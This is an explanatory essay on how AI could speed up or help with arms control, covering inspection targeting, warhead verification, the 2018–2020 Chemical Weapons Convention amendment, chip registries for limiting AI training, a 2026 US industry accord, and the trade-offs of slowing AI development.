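AI can help inspectors decide where to look. Allison and Herzog report that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is using machine learning to improve remote monitoring, and that software can flag unusual events in images and video. Intelligence agencies use similar tools for warning, but treaty inspectors also have members' declarations of what they hold. Software can compare these declarations with satellite images, trade records and sensor readings, and inspectors can then visit the sites where they do not match.

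In the earlier example of 10,000 suspected sites, analysts flagged 585, of which 90 were real weapons sites. At 20 visits a month, inspectors would need 29 months to visit all 585. If AI cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, inspectors would have 189 sites to visit, which would take less than ten months.

Inspectors also need ways to verify a claim without learning secrets, since fear of exposure has blocked many agreements. In *Nature* in 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without learning its design. A machine sends neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count those that arrive. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that should bring the total to an agreed number, such as 5,000. If a real warhead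 would add 3,000 to one detector, the owner loads it with 2,000. A fake produces different totals, but a real warhead brings every detector near 5,000, so the inspector learns only that it is genuine.

The owner might load false starting counts to hide a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on a warhead already known to be real. An owner who cheats has at most a 50 per cent chance of going undetected in one round and about a 3 per cent chance over five. Physicists have demonstrated the principle with metal cubes but not with real warheads.

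AI also makes evidence easier to forge. Spedding wants governments to develop fast ways to check for AI-generated content. A camera can add a digital signature to each image, which shows whether anyone altered the file later, but not whether someone staged the scene. Forgery is harder if inspectors can compare the images with data from satellites and sensors that the inspected state does not control.

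Rivals also distrust each other's software. Inspectors can check a simple instrument by asking for two copies, using one and taking the other apart, but taking apart a large AI model would not tell them how it will behave. Fujimoto and Benz contrast the use of such models with traditional verification, which relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Each side could therefore use its own AI to choose which sites to inspect, then judge compliance with instruments that both trust. This would not work if a state refused to let inspectors in.

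### Amending

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose, so it already covers new nerve agents. Members need to amend only the lists that guide declarations and inspections. They first did this after an attacker used a Novichok agent on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018.

| Step | Completed | Days taken |
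|---|---|---|
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit a formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| The OPCW's Executive Council approves it | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| The conference of all members adopts the new listings | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| The listings take effect | 7 June 2020 | 193 |

The whole process took 826 days, or about 27 months. Some governments had called for new listings in April 2018, but Kelle writes that they did not fully realise a member had to formally request them. Even a simple AI assistant could have told them about this requirement.

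Politics caused the longest delay. Members had 90 days to object to the council's decision, and Russia objected on day 85. Russia had proposed its own listings in five parts, which the council rejected because one part did not meet the criteria. The dispute then had to wait for the annual conference in November. According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position once other states accepted its revised additions. Without the objections, the listings could have taken effect about eight months earlier.

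The process was still fast by treaty standards, because parliaments did not have to ratify the change. The change took effect for every member 180 days after notification (OPCW, 2020). New treaties could use shorter periods for objection and notice. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even members who voted against them. A military power would be less willing to be outvoted on arms limits.

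In August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new listings took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent. The agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed, so only the general ban covered it. AI could help members predict such variants and list whole families of them, but it could also help an attacker find variants they had missed.

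### Limiting AI development

Governments could also limit AI development, the cause of the acceleration. A single limit could give negotiators more time to deal with many weapons, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Alternatives are pledges, treaties on particular weapons and controls on materials, which states could combine.

Inspectors would probably start with the chips. A few companies design and make nearly all the most advanced ones, so a registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory. A chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use one to two kilowatts, so a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 100 to 200 megawatts. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling systems and power lines.

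Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the correct answer comes back within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally save a record of the AI model in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they had produced that model, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

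1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This works only for registered chips whose records nobody has tampered with. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips that developers need. If the number falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,700 in three years and be much easier to hide. Limits on training also would not stop people from using existing models to develop weapons.

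American policy relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

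The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

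The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord involves only one government and does not limit what the companies may build, so it is not arms control. But it went from signature to deadlines in about two months, and experienced auditors would be useful to any later agreement between states.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Reason magazine warned in a November headline that it would criminalise today's AI. Even if Congress passed the bill, developers could continue in other countries unless those countries adopted similar limits.

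### Would slowing down help?

The case for slowing AI is that it will speed up research more than it speeds up diplomacy and the deployment of defences. In the earlier example of a research-heavy weapon, the weapon is ready after 2.8 years if AI makes research ten times faster, and after 4.7 years if a limit holds the increase to threefold. With the limit, a treaty that takes four years to negotiate would come eight months before the weapon instead of more than a year after it.

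A general slowdown would also delay the defence in that example from 10.4 years to 11.3, because it needs research too. The exposure window would still shrink, from 7.6 years to 6.7. For the production-heavy weapon, the window would grow from 2.2 years to 2.7. A general slowdown therefore helps most against weapons that depend mainly on research, but it also delays medicines and other useful work.

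The result is worse if only some states comply. If a rival continues at ten times the normal speed while the defender slows to three times, the rival has its research-heavy weapon after 2.8 years and the defender is exposed for 8.5 years. An agreement that nobody can verify could leave the states that keep it less safe than they would be without one. That risk is a reason to develop ways of monitoring chips now, before governments decide whether they want a limit.

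### The steps that depend on politics

Suppose a treaty takes 16 years: five to notice the need, one to draft, six to bargain, two to ratify and two to prepare verification. The total matches the median control lag found earlier, but the breakdown is invented. If AI makes noticing, drafting and preparing verification ten times faster, the treaty still takes 8.8 years. Eight of those years are spent on bargaining and ratification, where leaders and legislators have to decide what they are willing to give up.

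But political decisions can be quick. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, and American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical weapons in three days of talks. In both cases, leaders suddenly had a strong reason to agree. AI cannot create that reason, but experts could use it to prepare draft treaties and inspection methods for foreseeable weapons, much as scientists prepare prototype vaccines for families of viruses. Governments could then negotiate from these drafts when a crisis or a change of leadership made agreement possible.
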